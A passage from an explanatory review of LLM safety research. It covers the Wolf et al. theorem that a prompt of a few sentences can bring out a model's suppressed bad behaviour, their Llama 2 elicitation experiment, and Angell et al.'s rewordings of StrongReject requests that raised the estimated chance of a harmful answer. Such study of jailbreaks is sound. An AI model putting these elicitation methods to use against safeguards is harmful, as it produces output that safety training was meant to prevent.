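Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a stronger argument. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

π = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good

Safety training makes α small. But a prompt s changes the balance, and the odds in favour of the bad component become

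[α / (1 − α)] · [P_bad(s) / P_good(s)]

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is 100 times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After three sentences the odds are even, and after four the bad component is 100 times as likely as the good one.

The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to bring out the bad behaviour:

length = (1/β) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

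Here β instead means the least that each further sentence adds, on average, to the log-odds of the bad component. ε is how far the model's average behaviour may remain from that of the bad component, on a scale from −1 to 1. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the prompt needs about five sentences if α is one in a billion, and nine if α is one in a billion billion. Making a behaviour far rarer therefore lengthens the prompt only a little. Sampling several answers and keeping the safest doesn't help much either, because even with 1,000 answers an attacker would need only between one and two more sentences.

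Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the real bad component from a model, so they fine-tuned a second model to behave badly and prompted the chat model with its text. The chat model's behaviour turned bad after a few sentences, close to the predicted three. They also estimated β to be five times smaller in the model before safety training. From this they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

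The argument needs much more than a positive probability. It also assumes that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and that each new sentence adds evidence for it over the good one, and a softmax guarantees neither. Training a model to refuse after a harmful opening, as DOOR does, works against the second assumption, because harmful text in the prompt no longer makes further harmful text likely. The framework also assumes that every sentence has a true score for each behaviour, and the theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes. An attacker without access to a badly behaved copy would still have to find the right prompt.

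### When is a probability small enough?

A positive probability can be too small to matter. If a harmful answer has a probability of 10^-20 and users make a billion dangerous requests a day, it will appear about once every 270 million years on average. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes the same point about false statements. Earlier work had proved that no model can avoid them on every possible input. The paper proves that their probability can still be made negligible with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. It leaves open whether anyone could assemble such data in practice.

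The probability of a harmful answer depends heavily on the prompt. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the StrongReject requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer it harmfully with a probability of 5 × 10^-12. For the most dangerous rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 0.15%, or 300 million times as high. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps somewhat, but in ordinary sampling the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

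A developer therefore needs the probability of harmful output to be low across all the prompts that users might send, and a tiny value for one wording doesn't guarantee that. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but both groups came from the same rewording process, and an attacker searching for the worst prompt would not draw from it.
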